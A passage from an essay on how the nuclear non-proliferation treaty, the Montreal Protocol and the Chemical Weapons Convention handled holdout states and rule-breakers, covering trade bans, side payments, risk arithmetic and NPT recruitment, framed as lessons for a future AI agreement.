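# How past global risk regimes handled holdout states and noncompliant producers, and what this suggests for AI

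## Holdouts, rule-breakers and three treaties that faced them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each try to limit, by worldwide agreement, a danger that a single state could sustain on its own. None of them began with every state as a member, and all three have had members that broke the rules. Together they offer several decades of experience with the question of what happens when most producers of a danger accept limits but some do not. The outsiders may join later, stay out and do little harm, or be enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. Proposals for an international agreement on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question about developers who stay outside.

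### Outsiders, members in breach and private producers

A treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not consented to it, as de Anzizu (2023) explains in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, written for the negotiators of a planned treaty on plastic pollution. A non-party is a state that is not legally bound by a treaty or by a particular amendment to it. A holdout is a state, or in the case of AI a developer, that declines to join an agreement others have accepted.

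Plenty of non-parties have never refused anything. Afghanistan signed the CWC in January 1993 and ratified it in September 2003, and Angola joined only in 2015, according to a table of dates kept by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. A gap of that length can come from war or a slow legislature as easily as from a wish to keep the weapon. The states still outside the CWC differ in the same way. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, sent observers to the members' conference, while North Korea did not formally respond to any approach, as the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) records. (The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body in The Hague that administers the convention.)

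A member in breach is a state that has joined a treaty but breaks its rules, openly or in secret. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which appeared to have been destroyed under inspection by 2016. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Unlike with an outsider, the other members can demand access under rules the state has accepted, and they can take away its vote. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, under a new Syrian government, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

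A different problem arises when a private company or group keeps making a banned product in a country whose government has outlawed it. Treaties bind states, so they reach such producers only through national law. Article VII of the CWC requires every member to adopt measures to implement the treaty, a duty that the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) restates. From abroad, it can be hard to tell whether a factory is evading its government or being hidden by it. The remedies differ, because a government may welcome help policing a factory it has lost track of, but not one it is hiding.

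States can also move from one position to another. At the NPT's review conference in May 2026, the British delegate accused Iran of failing for more than two decades to cooperate fully with safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Iran's delegate replied that the nuclear powers were the violators because they refused to give up their arsenals. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a senior deputy said that several exit bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран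 подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Withdrawal would turn Iran from a member accused of breach into a non-party and end its duty under the treaty to accept inspections.

### What the three treaties ban, and who is outside

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It phases out the production and consumption of listed gases, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, with a few exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Industrialised members had to end non-exempt use of CFCs by 1996 and developing members by 2010. The protocol has 198 parties, made up of the European Union and 197 states, including every member of the United Nations, but some parties have not joined its amendments. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the controls to hydrofluorocarbons,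 replacement gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. By the end of October 2024, 160 states and the European Union had ratified it, which left 37 states unbound by the amendment.

The NPT entered into force in 1970. Its non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and keep the right to use peaceful nuclear energy. Five members (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep the weapons they had when the treaty was drawn up, though Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament. The United Nations counts 191 parties. *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, lists India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and North Korea as outside the treaty. The 191 must still include North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because only four of the 193 UN members never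 joined, and the Holy See and Palestine are also parties.

The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. A rule that a treaty starts only once enough states have ratified it is called a minimum participation clause. The convention bans members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold, under inspection. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people, so the convention allows chlorine for water treatment but not in a bomb. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. The OPCW counted 193 parties in August 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

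Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are therefore outside both weapons treaties, but the other holdouts differ. Egypt belongs to the NPT but rejects the CWC, while India and Pakistan belong to the CWC but reject the NPT. India even gave up a declared stockpile of about a thousand tonnes of chemical agent. All of these states joined the Montreal Protocol. So a state's refusal to join one treaty is weak evidence of whether it would accept limits in general.

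The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons but denies them to every other member. The CWC and the Montreal Protocol hold all their members to the same final obligations, and the Montreal Protocol varies only the timetable. A state that armed itself after the NPT's cut-off date would have to disarm before joining. The inequality also troubles existing members. When the 2026 review conference closed without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other states to keep their commitments while neglecting their own.

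### How much harm an outsider can do

An outsider may free ride by enjoying a benefit that others provide. A country that kept making CFCs would have benefited from the ozone layer's recovery as much as the countries that stopped. Leakage is a separate problem, in which a restricted activity moves to places the rules do not cover. De Anzizu argues that if members cut their output but keep trading with non-parties, the non-parties have a reason to produce more. The members' industries then lose business, and the search for safer alternatives slows. Leakage has occurred under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, where wildlife traders sent prohibited goods through non-parties to make them look legal. The members responded by tightening the rules on which foreign documents they would accept.

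How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. The size of an additive risk depends on the total of everyone's activity. Ozone loss is close to a pure case, since a tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it. If every state stops emitting except one that accounted for 5% of emissions, about 5% of the problem remains, and the members have most of what they wanted. Leakage can reduce this gain by shifting emissions to the outsider. If a tenth of the members' former 95% moves there, the remainder grows from 5% to 14.5%.

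A weakest-link risk is one that a single actor can bring about alone, whatever the others do. Suppose that five actors remain outside an agreement, and that each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each one gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, and all five do so with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.951. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

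or about 4.9% a year. Over ten years, on the same assumptions, it is 1 − 0.99^50, which is roughly 40%.

Both examples leave a remainder of about 5%. For the ozone-like risk, this means the world suffers a twentieth of the original harm, while for the other it means a one-in-twenty chance every year of suffering all of it. In the second case, an outsider with a tiny share of world output adds as much risk as a large one if both are equally likely to cause the catastrophe.

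Partial coverage can still reduce a weakest-link risk. If a hundred actors each had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, and an agreement that made 95 of them safe would cut it to 4.9%. This calculation assumes that the actors' chances are independent, which may not be true if, for instance, they all copy the same faulty design. It also assumes that each outsider's chance stays at 1%, but it may rise if outsiders take up the work that members have abandoned.

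Real dangers mix the two types. On its page about universal membership, the OPCW takes the weakest-link view that the world lives under the threat of chemical weapons being used as long as they may exist in any country. One would expect that view from an organisation whose task is to bring in the last four states, but it leaves out the additive part. A world with 72,304 fewer tonnes of chemical agent is safer even if some remains. Nuclear weapons show the same mixture. Nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and 90% of those were American or Russian, according to SIPRI figures in Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026). India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together therefore hold less than a tenth of the total, but any one of them could start a nuclear war.

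### What the members can do about it

Governments have tried seven broad responses to states that stay out or break the rules:

- They can exclude outsiders from trade, through a rule that forbids members to trade the controlled goods with non-parties (a non-party trade ban, which the Montreal Protocol contains).
- They can pay, and a side payment may take the form of money, technology or any other benefit that a state receives for joining or complying.
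- A poorer or more dependent state can have extra time, as developing countries did with CFCs.
- Supplier controls, which are agreed limits on exports of the materials and equipment needed to make the controlled thing, slow a state down whether or not it ever joins.
- Members can threaten a state with sanctions or force, or else protect it through an alliance so that it has less reason to want the weapon.
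- They can stigmatise the weapon, so that owning or using it costs a government its reputation.
- Where all this fails, they can tolerate the outsider's position and try to contain it, by discouraging use and preventing the spread of what it has to others.

Some of these work by changing what the outsider wants, and others by limiting what it can do. A trade ban can do both, but it has little effect while most of the world's trade is outside the treaty. It becomes more effective as membership grows, possibly until membership reaches a tipping point, beyond which each remaining outsider does better by joining. Supplier controls can work even if the target still doesn't want to comply, but every important supplier has to take part, so the holdout problem can recur among suppliers.

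Governments have usually applied several of these measures at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked. De Anzizu attributes the Montreal Protocol's universal membership to its trade provisions. But the treaty also came to offer developing countries money and later deadlines, and it is impossible to tell from membership figures alone how much each measure contributed. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste also forbids its members to trade the controlled goods with non-parties, yet the United States has never ratified it. The comparison with Montreal is imperfect, though, because Article 11 of the Basel Convention lets members make separate agreements with non-parties, which reduces the disadvantage of staying out.

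Each kind of evidence addresses part of this difficulty and has its own weakness. Case histories can show what a government feared or asked for just before it changed course, although officials do not always give their real reasons. Atmospheric measurements can reveal production that no government has declared, but not why it happened. In a mathematical model or laboratory experiment, a researcher can change one mechanism and hold the rest fixed, but only by replacing states with equations or with volunteers playing for small sums. Statistical studies compare many real states. Their main danger is the selection effect, the error of crediting a treaty with restraint that its members would have shown anyway, as when a state that never wanted nuclear weapons promises not to build them.

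## Case history: how the ozone treaty brought in every state

Governments made modest commitments in Montreal in September 1987. Industrialised members promised to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs within about a decade, and to freeze those of three halons, related gases common in fire extinguishers. Most developing countries had taken little part in the talks and stayed outside the treaty. They used small amounts of CFCs, but many millions more people were becoming able to afford refrigerators and air conditioners. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites an estimate from the time that India and China alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. Growth on that scale outside the treaty would have undone much of what its members achieved.

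### Article 4: shutting outsiders out of the trade

The protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, set out in Article 4, took effect in steps. From 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty came into force, every member had to ban imports of the listed CFCs and halons from non-parties. A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993, according to the current wording in *Article 4* from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Outside producers therefore lost their customers in member countries as soon as the import ban began, while outside states that bought their CFCs abroad had three more years to join before their supply stopped.

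In the original 1987 text, the export ban bound only developing members. Industrialised members could still sell to non-members, but from 1993 those sales counted against their own consumption limits. The treaty calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, imports nothing and sells 20 tonnes to a non-member. Until the end of 1992, its consumption was 80 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract the sale, so its consumption was 100 tonnes. If its limit was 80, it had to give up the sale or cut domestic use by 20 tonnes. The OECD study *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the rule was meant to give exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments extended the outright export ban to all members, which made the counting rule much less important.

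The members next restricted trade in goods containing the chemicals, since a non-party could otherwise have exported its CFCs inside refrigerators. They listed six kinds of product: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment for homes and businesses, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for making foam). The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it then had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. The members never made similar lists for chemicals added to the treaty later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any such ban could start.

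Article 4 also raised the possibility of a much wider ban, on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. In the late 1980s this covered a huge range of products, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty required the members to decide within five years whether such a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that inspectors could sometimes find traces of the chemicals, at great expense, but that CFCs used as a solvent to clean electronic parts left no detectable trace. The panel concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members accepted this and, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, declared the ban "not feasible" at that stage, while asking the panel to revisit the question from time to time.

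Two further paragraphs of the treaty are weak supplier controls. Members must discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making and using the chemicals, and they may not give new subsidies, credits or guarantees for the export of plants that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt.

Paragraph 8 exempts a non-party from the trade bans if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's controls and has supplied data to prove it. The 1987 version lifted only the restrictions on imports from such a state, but the current one also lifts those on exports to it. A government that objected to joining could therefore keep its trade by doing what members did. The exemption also gave members a legal defence. World trade law generally forbids import and export bans and unequal treatment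 of trading partners, so a non-party might have challenged Article 4. Members could reply that they were discriminating based on a state's conduct rather than its membership. Nobody had brought a case by 1997, even though the best opportunity had been in the early years, when more states were outside the treaty.

Paragraph 9 covers members that accept the original treaty but not its later amendments. Members can vote to speed up the timetable for a chemical already under control, and the change binds all of them six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. They used this procedure to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out in industrialised countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Paragraph 9 therefore treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a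 non-party for that chemical. For example, a member that had not ratified the London Amendment of 1990 could still trade in the original CFCs, but from August 1993 it faced a ban on trade in carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that the amendment had added. In 1997, 116 of the protocol's 163 members had ratified the London Amendment, so the rule applied to the other 47 unless they qualified for the exemption.

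A developing country that made no CFCs would lose its legal supply from members in 1993 if it stayed outside the treaty. If it joined, it could keep buying CFCs, and even use more of them, for years. DeSombre describes joining as the obvious way for such a country to secure its access to the chemicals the treaty was abolishing.

### South Korea's exports

South Korea is the OECD study's most important example of a holdout that the trade ban brought in. It could probably have managed without imported chemicals, since domestic production of ozone-depleting substances rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. But Korea had a large and growing electronics industry, which exported goods worth $13.5 billion in 1989. The industry's main markets were the United States and Europe, whose governments had joined the treaty and might have to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. Korea joined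 in 1992.

Money is a weaker explanation in this case. Early estimates of Korea's cost of adapting were much higher than the sums it could expect from the treaty's fund for developing countries. Korea later agreed to the other members' request not to draw on the fund at all, but it had already joined by then, so this does not prove that Korean ministers had no hope of money in 1992. The OECD also lists other reasons that applied to every country at the time, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help, the longer deadline for developing countries, and signals from multinational companies that CFCs had no future.

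Electronics factories used CFCs mainly as cleaning solvents, so most of the exports at risk were goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. The treaty's members had not banned such goods when Korea joined, and a year later they found that they could not enforce a ban. If Korea joined because it feared for its electronics trade, it was responding to a threat that the members could not carry out. The threat may have worked because nobody yet knew this, and because exporters choosing equipment that would last for years could not wait to find out. The evidence for this fear is circumstantial, since it consists of Korea's dependence on exports and the date it joined rather than any record of its government's discussions.

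### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

A trade ban is a weaker threat to a country that can make the chemicals itself and sell the products at home. Together, India and China had nearly 40% of the world's population, and both could produce CFCs. DeSombre points out that if such producers had stayed outside the treaty, they could also have supplied other holdouts. The ban would then have pushed the holdouts into a trading bloc instead of isolating them.

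The negotiators of 1987 had offered developing countries more time. A developing member that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years, and could meanwhile raise its consumption if it stayed below that level. Industrialised members could exceed their production limits by up to 15% of their starting level to supply these countries, so that the countries would have less reason to build factories. Even so, according to DeSombre, the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined by the time the London Amendment was negotiated were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

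India and China made clear that they would join only if others helped to pay. After hard bargaining, the members agreed in London in 1990 to set up what became the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing members the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense the treaty causes, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Industrialised members finance it according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues. Developing and industrialised countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, which tries to decide by consensus. If the committee votes, a proposal needs a majority in each group, so neither group can impose conditions or approve funding without support from the other.

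The initial budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the members set aside another $80 million for the accession of India and China, which increased the total by half. These sums were small compared with the trade at stake, since American companies alone sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987. The United States opposed the fund at first because it feared that developing countries would expect similar payments in every later environmental treaty. DeSombre finds that the major global environmental agreements that followed did include such provisions.

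China joined soon after the London meeting, India followed in 1992, and almost all other developing countries joined over the next few years. By September 1997 only 24 states had not joined, most of them newly independent or at war. Together they had about 120 million inhabitants, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

Joining did not bring quick cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each gas does to ozone, rose by 95% in China (to 90,900 tonnes), by 193% in India (to 7,000 tonnes) and by 15% in South Korea. The treaty allowed these increases. Over the same period, consumption fell by 88% in the European Union and to about zero in the United States. The large developing countries had accepted an obligation that would take effect later, and it was uncertain whether they would honour it.

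Extra time and payment gave developing countries a reason to expand production before cutting it. A country that built new plants gained cheap chemicals for a decade, a higher starting point for its cuts, and a claim to more compensation for closing the plants. The OECD reports that some countries rapidly acquired production capacity to qualify for more money. In 1996 China applied for a grant to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The treaty fund's executive committee eventually refused to finance such projects. It ruled that plants built after August 1995 could not receive money for conversion or closure, and it required applicants to show that their total consumption of the chemical would fall.

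DeSombre feared in 2000 that the growing output of the large developing producers would let them demand ever more money or refuse to stop production. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, similarly argues that developing countries could have obtained larger side payments than they did. It adds that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable. The large producers did close their CFC industries, apart from some illegal production, and the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Through the members' luck or skill, the cost of compliance stayed low enough for the fund to cover.

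### DuPont and the search for substitutes

The price was low partly because industry found replacements faster and more cheaply than almost anyone had expected. On one common account, this was the real reason the treaty succeeded. DuPont, the largest American producer, had alternatives to sell, so the United States supported a ban, and other countries followed because giving up CFCs no longer cost them much.

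DeSombre disputes the first part of this account. DuPont had found new propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped research into other CFC substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during negotiations for a protocol. That year the American industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, still saw no fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future. DuPont was more hopeful, announcing in October 1986 that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. So in 1987 the development of substitutes still depended on regulation. Many would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and no company would develop a product at that price unless the law obliged its customers to buy it.

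American companies backed an international agreement because it would put foreign competitors under the same restrictions they faced and create export markets for whichever firm developed the best substitutes. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and stricter national rules seemed inevitable. In 1988, soon after the protocol was adopted, DuPont and the telephone company AT&T announced competitively priced alternatives for uses that included electronics and food packaging. National taxes then narrowed the remaining price gap between CFCs and their substitutes. The American tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995.

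Many users also discovered that they could do without this family of chemicals. In 1989 DuPont expected such alternatives, like cleaning circuit boards with water, to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000. By 1993 it had raised the estimate to 49%. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that its boards needed less cleaning.

Market demand affected the holdouts too. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The treaty's ban on products containing CFCs was not yet in force, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. The OECD mentions consumer preferences in the main markets as an influence, and foreign buyers may also have been preparing for the ban. The experience helped persuade China to bring its phase-out date forward by five years.

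### Trade, money or cheap substitutes

De Anzizu credits the trade provisions for universal participation, but DeSombre says the Multilateral Fund is what made it possible. The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the two.

The order of events gives some support to the explanation that money brought developing countries in. The 1987 text already contained the trade ban and the ten-year delay, yet most developing countries stayed out until the members agreed on the fund. But the import ban had begun only in January 1990, the export ban was approaching, and substitutes were coming onto the market. A country that joined in 1991 or 1992 could have been responding to any of these.

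De Anzizu and DeSombre disagree less than it first appears, because different mechanisms suited different kinds of state. DeSombre accepts that the trade ban gave countries without CFC factories a strong reason to join. Her argument is about the producer countries, which could supply themselves. South Korea fell between the two groups, since it could supply nearly all its own chemicals but depended heavily on foreign customers for its electronics.

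The OECD describes how the trade ban and the fund may have reinforced each other. While India and China were outside the treaty, non-parties had a potentially large market among themselves, which weakened the ban. The fund brought the two countries in. On this account, the $80 million did much more than add two members, because it took membership past the tipping point. The explanation fits the dates well but is hard to test, because the world went through the process only once and nobody can observe what would have happened with only the fund or only the ban.

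Substitutes lowered the cost of accepting the treaty, so donors could offer less money and the trade ban needed to exert less pressure. Many substitutes were still expensive in 1990, which may explain why India and China insisted on payment that year.

DeSombre concludes more broadly that the conditions were unusually favourable. The chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses, unlike the many activities that cause climate change. Scientists could settle the uncertainty about the damage relatively easily. The rich countries were the main cause of the problem and the most worried about it, so they were willing to regulate their own industries before asking anything of others. The companies that made the harmful product were also well placed to profit from its replacement. These conditions helped make the members' threats and offers affordable, though they would not have brought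 India into the treaty by themselves. Using the same trade ban and kind of fund for a product without good substitutes would cost a group of countries much more.

### Help for members in breach

The protocol treats members that break its rules much more leniently than states that never joined. A non-party faces an automatic trade ban unless it can prove that it complies. A member that misses its targets goes before a ten-member Implementation Committee, which seeks an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting. Members can also report themselves. The drafters reasoned that many failures would come from technical or economic problems, and that putting a government on trial would make it defensive, which would harm the ozone layer.

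Russia was the main test of how the treaty handled noncompliance in the 1990s. It was a large producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had left it unable to meet the deadlines for industrialised countries. By 1997 Russia, Latvia and Lithuania were all in general breach of the treaty, and had reported this themselves. The members recommended international aid. These countries could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because they were former communist economies, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund that had by then approved ozone projects worth nearly $120 million in 11 countries.

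The members combined the help with some pressure. Russia limited its exports of the chemicals from July 1996. In 1997 the members adopted a rule that any country still producing a chemical after its deadline must stop exporting used or recycled supplies of it, because such exports were a common cover for smuggling. At the same meeting they adopted a system of import and export licences, but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to introduce one.

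This leniency can give a government a reason to join without meaning to comply, if breaking the rules as a member has milder consequences than staying outside. The members limited this risk by making some benefits of membership conditional. From 1994, for instance, a developing country could lose its right to the later deadlines if it failed to report its starting level of consumption within a year after the fund approved its national plan.

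### The Kigali Amendment and the 2033 trade ban

Every state has now joined the original protocol and all its amendments up to 1999, so their bans on trade with non-parties no longer apply to anyone. Some states have still not ratified the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and under paragraph 9 any state that has not done so will count as a non-party for those gases.

The amendment copies the earlier methods with some changes. Developing countries again get more time. Industrialised members began their cuts in 2019, while most developing ones had to freeze their consumption from 2024 and a second group has until 2028. Money again comes from the Multilateral Fund. The trade ban covers both imports and exports of HFCs. Under the official text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the ban takes effect on 1 January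 2033, provided that at least 70 members have ratified by then, a number passed long ago. The other provisions needed only 20 ratifications and took effect in 2019. The higher threshold is a minimum participation clause for the trade ban alone, and it prevents a small group of members from closing their markets to most of the world.

The Ozone Secretariat's note for governments, *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017), presents the coming ban as a reason to ratify before 2033. It also points to the fund and warns that industries in non-party states could lose export markets even earlier if they keep obsolete technology. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* records 169 ratifications on 7 November 2025. A year later, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The secretariat had hoped for all 198 to ratify by the members' meeting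 that month.

The 22 states that have not ratified include Sudan, Yemen, Libya and Ukraine, which have all been through recent wars; oil and gas producers such as Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Qatar; and very small states such as Monaco and Dominica. All 22 accept the rest of the protocol. They make up a small share of the world's population. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) calculates that the 175 parties that had ratified by October 2026 represented more than 92% of it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year.

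Almost nine-tenths of the parties have accepted the amendment at least six years before its trade ban takes effect in 2033. Some may have acted early because they expected the ban, as the secretariat advised. But their decisions cannot show that exclusion from trade works in practice, and they could also have been motivated by the fund, the wish to limit global warming, or the habit of cooperation within a treaty that had already succeeded. If the remaining states ratify faster as 2033 approaches, that would be clearer evidence that the ban influences states.

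The members are becoming more careful with their money. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Their technical panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks, so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of it. The secretariat considers the sum adequate, but developing countries still have to make most of their HFC cuts.

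## Case history: states outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

The only substitute for nuclear weapons was a promise of protection from a country that already had them, whereas countries that gave up CFCs could soon buy other refrigerants. For a government that feared its neighbour, joining the NPT could mean giving up what it saw as its best defence, so offers of money or trade were less likely to persuade it.

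### The bargain and three refusals

A non-nuclear member of the NPT accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In exchange, it gets easier access to reactors, fuel and expertise for peaceful use, and some assurance that neighbours under the same inspections are not secretly arming. The nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament, but with no deadline. The treaty was still a good deal for a country with no plans for a bomb and no dangerous neighbours. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because each had reasons to consider it a bad deal for itself.

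The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India did not test until 1974. To join, India would have had to renounce nuclear weapons while China, its stronger rival, could keep them, and it had failed to obtain a guarantee of protection from the existing nuclear powers. Indian governments have also objected in principle to a treaty that allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

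Pakistan's main concern was India, and it long said that it would join the treaty if India did. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister, as saying Pakistanis were ready to "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Israel secretly built its first bomb in 1967, when most of its neighbours refused to recognise it as a state. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a published debate about American non-proliferation policy, recounts the historian Avner Cohen's description of an unwritten deal in 1969. Prime Minister Golda Meir promised President Richard Nixon that Israel would not test a weapon and would keep saying that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to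 the region. In return, the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. The United States, the one government with real influence over Israel, had therefore given up on recruiting it before the treaty took effect in 1970.

The members' formal position has changed little since then. A paper for their 2024 preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2024) called on states outside the treaty to join "without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States", which would require India, Pakistan and Israel to disarm first.

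### Why some states needed only the treaty

Most governments needed much less persuasion. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the treaty as an offer by the nuclear powers to buy restraint from everyone else. Each state in the model has one local rival. The intensity of the rivalry, z, measures what the state would gain by being the only one of the two with the bomb, and c is the cost of building it. The nuclear powers can pay a reward a for joining and impose a penalty d for staying out. A state joins if

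a + d ≥ z − c.

If z is 10, c is 3 and d is 2, the reward must be at least 5. In a milder rivalry, where z is 4, the penalty is enough without a reward.

A state might also join and then cheat. If q is the chance that a cheat escapes detection and s is the penalty for those caught, honesty pays only if

a + s ≥ (z − c) / (1 − q).

In the first example, with q at one half, the right-hand side is 14, so a reward of 5 requires a penalty for cheating of at least 9. If the nuclear powers doubled the penalty for staying out to 4, they could cut the reward to 3, but the penalty for cheating would have to rise to 11 because a state caught cheating would have less reward to lose. Forcing reluctant states to join allows smaller rewards but makes it more important to police those states afterwards.

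The nuclear powers also had to choose between one offer to everyone and separate deals. In a hypothetical case, ten states would accept minimum rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each agreement costs 3 to negotiate. A single treaty that all ten would accept must give every state 10, for a total cost of 103 including negotiation. Ten separate deals would cost 85. A treaty with the three states that would accept the least, plus separate deals with the other seven, would cost only 82. If each state's restraint is worth 12 to the nuclear powers, they will leave out the most reluctant state, because a deal with it would cost 13.

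Verdier finds all three outcomes in the history of the NPT. The treaty alone was enough to win over Sweden, for example. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that bound West Germany removed the main reason for a Swedish bomb. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had no use for nuclear weapons and wanted fuel for research reactors. Norway ruled out a bomb because NATO protected it. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted too much in return for joining, and the nuclear powers punished them by restricting their access to nuclear technology.

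Records for 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the treaty during the period studied, give the account some support. In Verdier's analysis, a state in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41% less likely to ratify at any given time than a similar state without one. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union made ratification 71% more likely. However, members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, joined more slowly than others, which Verdier cannot readily explain.

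### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

A state can discourage an ally from building nuclear weapons by protecting it, which makes the weapons less necessary, and by threatening to withdraw that protection if the ally pursues them. The United States did both with South Korea.

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. South Korea then arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium for a bomb from used reactor fuel. According to Verdier, the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, while promising to keep its troops there.

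South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 but did not give up the French plant until early the following year. The government was therefore still trying to obtain the means to make a bomb when it joined, and American pressure had to continue afterwards. The threat was powerful because South Korea depended on the United States for both its electricity plans and its defence against North Korea.

Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970, but the United States still had to stop a similar project there in 1975 and 1976. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of continuing work, the United States made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

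Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, distinguishes formal commitment to the rules from effective commitment. South Korea and Taiwan committed formally years before they committed effectively, and their allies had to secure the effective commitment.

### How the United States recruited members

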